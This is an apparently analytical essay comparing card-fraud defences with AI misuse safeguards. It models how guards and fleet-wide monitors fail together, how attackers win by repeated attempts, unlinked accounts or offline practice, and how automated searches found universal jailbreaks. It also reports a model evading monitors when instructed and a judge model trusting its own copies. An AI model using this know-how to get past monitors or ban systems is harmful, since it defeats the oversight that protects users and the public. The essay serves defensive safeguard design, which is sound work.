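The chip on a payment card works so well because its cryptographic codes are virtually impossible to forge. Criminals have to look for a way around it. A model's refusals come from training, and testers keep finding inputs that defeat them. The first layer of defense is therefore weaker in AI than in payments, and monitoring has to make up for more.

Losses from card fraud are also limited and mostly refundable. The average British case costs £158, and banks fully refund the customer in more than 98% of unauthorized cases, according to UK Finance research quoted by FF News. A refund restores the victim's account, although the criminal keeps the money and someone else bears the loss. No similar remedy exists for a leaked document or an attack with a weapon.

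Even for cards, this protection is patchier than British customers might expect. The Federal Reserve reports that American cardholders' share of debit fraud losses at larger banks rose from less than 2% in 2011 to 21.8% in 2023. In the EEA, payment service users bore 38% of card losses in 2024, and their share ranged from 12% to more than 87% depending on the country.

Banks learn from millions of confirmed frauds a year because cardholders check their statements and want their money back. The victim of a phishing email usually can't tell that an AI model wrote it, let alone which provider's model, and the person who asked for it won't complain. Prompt injection is closer to card fraud, since the account holder may notice that an agent sent the wrong email. Some payment fraud also goes unlabeled for years, because people can take that long to realize that an investment was a scam.

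A bank can let a small random sample of suspicious payments through to find out how many were legitimate, losing some money in exchange for better data. An AI provider might do this with suspected spam, but not with suspected requests for help with a biological weapon.

Liability rules gave American shops a reason to buy chip terminals. The share of in-person credit and debit payments that used both a chip card and a chip terminal rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund many customers who were tricked into authorizing payments, and in the first year they returned 88% of the losses the rules cover. UK Finance complains that technology companies have no such duty, though 66% of these frauds begin online. It represents the banks that pay the refunds, but its point about incentives also applies to AI providers. An AI provider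 loses revenue when it turns away an honest customer, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. The lawsuits against OpenAI could change this if courts make the company pay for that harm.

Privacy is another difference, because a conversation may reveal a patient's diagnosis and fears, while a card record may just show a visit to a clinic. SynchroTrap needs only account numbers and the time, internet address and target of each action. Detecting a harmful task split between accounts, the harder part of AI monitoring, usually requires some knowledge of what people wrote and is therefore more intrusive.

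### What an AI provider can still learn

The best-supported lesson is that attackers switch to other methods and targets when one becomes harder to exploit. A company that reports a falling jailbreak rate should therefore also publish figures for stolen accounts, prompt injection and attacks on its older models. Otherwise the falling rate may hide a shift to other attacks, as a bank's fraud figures could if they covered only counterfeit cards. Tracking these shifts is harder for AI providers than for banks, because attackers can move to another company's model and disappear from the first company's figures.

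The threshold formula also applies here, but when the possible harm is very large, it can justify refusing everyone. Suppose that one session in a million on some dangerous subject contributes to a disaster costing £10 billion, so that the expected harm is £10,000 a session. If refusing an honest user costs £5, then under the formula the provider should refuse every session unless a monitor can show that the session's probability of contributing to a disaster is below one in two billion. No monitor has enough confirmed cases to measure probabilities that small. A provider therefore has good reason to block a few narrow subjects outright and make exceptions for customers it has vetted. For spam or petty fraud, where L is small, it can accept more misses and interrupt fewer people.

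Fraud detection also suggests that good feedback can matter more than a clever model, though the evidence is less direct. SynchroTrap measures similarity with simple arithmetic, and much of its value came from having data on every account and from what Facebook could do with the results, such as training fast classifiers to block later attacks. In a British trial, intelligence from banks raised a major online platform's detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. Neither example directly compares better feedback with a better model, but Peng and colleagues' retrained guard improved more consistently when it was given more attack variants than when a stronger model wrote them.

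AI providers could collect more of this feedback. When an agent does something unusual, the provider can ask its owner whether they wanted it, as a bank does with an unusual payment. Providers could also get more labels by making it easy to report a hijacked agent. Users who deliberately misuse an agent have no reason to answer honestly, so for those cases providers would have to rely more on investigations, reports from outside victims and planted tests.

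## Whether the two layers fail together

A payment card's chip and the bank's scoring system protect more together than either does alone, because a criminal who defeats one still has to get past the other. For AI models, the same benefit depends on how often an attack that beats the guard also beats the monitor. If the guard misses a share g of attacks, the monitor misses a share m, and their errors are independent, then

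share missed by both = g · m

A guard that misses 1% and a monitor that misses 10% would together miss 0.1%, or one attack in 1,000.

A single shared weakness can greatly increase the share of attacks that both systems miss. Suppose 0.5% of attacks use a disguise that neither system recognizes. The guard and the monitor can still miss 1% and 10% overall, but together they now miss about 0.55%, more than five times the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent. Making the monitor better at catching other attacks can't bring the joint miss rate below 0.5%. In practice the rate would probably rise, because attackers who discover the disguise will keep using it.

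Without assuming independence, the formula is

share missed by both = g · (share of the guard's misses that the monitor also misses)

A provider can measure the second factor by testing the monitor only on attacks that have already gotten past the guard. The monitor's score on attacks in general doesn't measure it.

### Where shared weaknesses come from

The same disguise may fool two systems built from the same model. For example, when METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack on Hugging Face, Sol often accepted the explanations of the agents it was judging, some of which were also Sol. Systems from different companies can still share a weakness if they learned from similar examples or follow policies that omit the same kind of harm.

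A fleet-wide monitor can also inherit the guard's mistakes. In the earlier example of Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor, five requests scoring 0.45 each added up to 2.25, which passed the threshold of 2. If a disguise lowers each score to 0.05, the total is only 0.25, too low to trigger a review.

OpenAI tries to keep its safeguards from sharing weaknesses, or to "decorrelate our safeguards", by training Astra's refusals of biological misuse separately from its classifiers and offline tools. It publishes separate scores for the refusals and the misuse monitor, but readers can't tell from these scores how often one attack gets past both.

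Anthropic has better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues compared their linear probe with two classifiers that read the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the two text classifiers' scores matched each other more closely than the probe's scores matched the larger classifier's. Combining the two text classifiers helped modestly, while adding the probe to the larger one helped much more. All three used Anthropic's models and similar training data, so the probe's advantage presumably came from reading the protected model's internal activity instead of the text. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same exchanges they reported results on, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they are.

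Changing the wording of a request to disguise it doesn't change the card that paid for it, which is a reason to expect a fleet-wide monitor that uses payment details, timing or an account's history to fail somewhat independently of the individual instances.

### Controlled comparisons of combined defences

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of defences against five representative attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Input guards check only the request, while output guards check the request and reply together. The last column below is a rough estimate of how well each combination would have worked if its parts had failed independently.

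| Combination | Measured cut in attack success | Estimate if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two output guards | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| Four output guards | 87.6% | 97.3% |
| Two input guards followed by two output guards | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| A filter for unusual text and a small input guard | 69.6% | 62.8% |

The two output guards cut attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% when used alone. Adding two more guards of the same kind improved the result by only four percentage points, and attacks still succeeded more than four times as often as they would have if the guards failed independently. The text filter and the small guard, however, did better together than they would have if they failed independently, probably because they caught different attacks. Combining two weak defences can therefore be worthwhile when they miss different attacks.

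These estimates are approximate because Luo and Han counted an attack as successful if any of up to 80 tries worked, then averaged over several attacks. Each attack used a single message and none of the defences compared accounts, so the results cover combinations of guards within one instance and don't measure how well a guard works with a fleet-wide monitor.

Extra guards also add false alarms, since any one of them can block a request. Without added defences, GPT-5.4-mini refused none of 250 harmless requests that tend to provoke mistaken refusals. Two input guards and two output guards together rejected 8.0% of them, while a lighter pair of input guards rejected 1.2%. The rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower.

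Overlap can also make a second defence nearly redundant. OpenAI tested agents on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, where a careless agent might leak data or buy something without permission. Each model was tested with and without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The same proportional reduction would have lowered Astra's rate to about 1.4%. Astra's training had apparently already prevented many of the mistakes the policy was meant to stop.

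### The race between success and detection

Multiplying miss rates treats an attack as a single event, but an attacker who fails can try again. Each failure also gives the provider a chance to notice.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s. After a failed attempt, the provider notices with probability p and ends the attack. Otherwise, the attacker tries again with the same chances as before. If W is the attacker's overall chance of winning, then

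W = s + (1 − s)(1 − p)·W

The first term covers an immediate success, and the second covers an unnoticed failure followed by a fresh start. Solving for W gives

W = s / (s + (1 − s)·p)

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | W if p = 0.5% | W if p = 5% | W if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% | 95% | 67% |
| 1% | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |

Robustness makes monitoring effective by forcing attackers to try repeatedly. If each attempt has a success rate of s = 50%, a monitor that detects 5% of failed attempts is almost useless, because the average attack lasts only about two attempts. At s = 0.1%, the average attack lasts about 20 attempts, and the same monitor stops 98% of attackers.

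Monitoring may help prevent even a harm that needs only one answer, because a robust model makes the attacker send many requests to get that answer. Redwood Research's calculation relied instead on the harm itself taking many requests.

Testers of Anthropic's latest published guard found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, which suggests how low s might be. If s were one in 198,000 and p were 5%, an attacker would win about one race in 10,000. That is probably too optimistic. The estimate rests on a single success, and s rises as real attackers learn from their failures. The testers also had to get answers to more than five of eight questions, which is harder than getting one.

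The guard helps with p too, because every blocked request leaves a record. But honest users also get blocked. If a guard refuses 0.05% of requests at random, someone who sends 300 a month has a 14% chance of at least one refusal, so banning people after the first would be unreasonable. If the provider waits for N recorded failures, the attacker's chance becomes

1 − (1 − W)^N

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (s = 1%) and the provider records every failure. If it bans the account after the third failure, the attacker has about a 3% chance of succeeding before the ban. That chance rises to about 17% if the monitor detects only one failure in 20, even if the provider bans the account at the first detection. A biologist doing legitimate work may also get three refusals quickly, so someone should review the account before banning it.

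The same formula applies when an attacker has N accounts that the provider can't link. With s at 0.1% and p at 5%, the attacker's chance of success is 2% with one account, 18% with ten and 86% with 100. An attacker with an unlimited supply eventually succeeds, after using about 51 accounts on average, so detection only adds the cost of replacing accounts. Attackers can also practise on a model they run themselves, where the provider sees none of their failures. If the finished attack also works on the provider's model, they may need only a few attempts that the provider can see.

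### The UK institute's recommendation

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, reports that an automated search found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's and OpenAI's guards. The institute thinks it may be very difficult to stop such searches just by improving guards that judge one interaction at a time. It recommends adding *batch-level monitoring*, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions, and avoiding any single point of failure.

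The institute tested on accounts exempt from bans, and says repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned. In the formula, this exemption sets p to zero, so W equals 1 for any s above zero. The finding is therefore strong evidence against relying on a guard alone, but it doesn't show that the search would have worked against a guard backed by bans. The institute's post also doesn't report a test of the monitoring it recommends.

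Banning an account for repeated flags is a simple form of batch-level monitoring, and it requires much less data than searching everyone's conversations. A provider could store a count of each account's recent flags without keeping the conversations. The provider would need more information to find an attacker who spreads attempts over many accounts, or to check whether a flagged user had a good reason for asking.

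Adding more safeguards to each exchange is not a substitute for fleet-wide monitoring. CNAS points out that a harmful request now has to get past several machine learning systems instead of one, yet the institute's experts have broken such safeguards within hours.

### How current systems combine the layers

OpenAI describes Astra's defences against cyber misuse as a combination of trained refusals, real-time classifiers, and offline detection and disruption. These can back one another up, but the two tiers inside the real-time misuse monitor can't, because the monitor stops an attack only if both tiers flag it. The second tier reduces false alarms but also increases the number of missed attacks. If the first tier missed 2% of attacks and the second missed 10% of the rest, the monitor would miss 11.8% in total, more than either tier alone.

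OpenAI reduces the first tier's misses by using several classifiers, any of which can send material to the second tier. Some read the protected model's internal activity, and OpenAI trains these separately for each model.

Evidence from earlier sessions can also make an instance harder to attack. OpenAI's stricter refusals for high-risk accounts lower s for a suspicious user without an immediate ban, so a mistake harms an honest user less. They also make the layers depend on each other, because an attacker whom the risk assessment misses never faces the stricter refusals. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context across conversations for these accounts. It has a separate feature for self-harm and violence that combines safety signals from several conversations.

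The monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself doesn't cover Astra in OpenAI's Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

Anthropic similarly combines real-time guards with offline analysis and bans. Cunningham and colleagues describe the guard for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a probe paired with a classifier. A further layer wouldn't have to be very reliable to be useful. If it caught only 30% of the attacks that every other layer misses, 30% fewer would get through.

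### Which layer to rely on for each threat

The best division of work between the two layers depends on how many chances the provider has to prevent serious harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI is less concerned about one answer getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with several steps. OpenAI presents this expectation as a hypothesis, which would be less reassuring if models became able to give complete plans in one reply.

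For large operations such as spam, a pattern across sessions may be the only clear evidence. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", partly to avoid disrupting ordinary users.

Failed prompt injections are harder for the provider to link because they occur in the victims' sessions. The provider has to connect them through the malicious page or email instead of the attacker's account. It can block a page it recognizes, but the attacker can put the same instructions on another page.

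The provider can't see attempts to compromise downloaded models. Davies found that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

| Threat | Layer that bears most of the weight | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A single irreversible action | Per-instance robustness, backed by limits on what the agent may do | A ban or patch comes too late. Monitoring helps only if the attacker fails visibly before succeeding |
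| A long project | Fleet-wide monitoring, if the provider can link the requests | Each request is another chance to notice the attacker. A robust model adds to the number of failed attempts |
| Mass low-value abuse | Fleet-wide monitoring | Each session does little harm and may look ordinary, but volume and repetition can reveal the operation |
| Hijacked agents | Per-instance robustness, with confirmation before risky steps | The attacker needs no account, and the agent already has its owner's permissions. Monitoring mainly protects later victims |
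| Downloaded models | Neither | Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do. The main decision is whether to release the weights |
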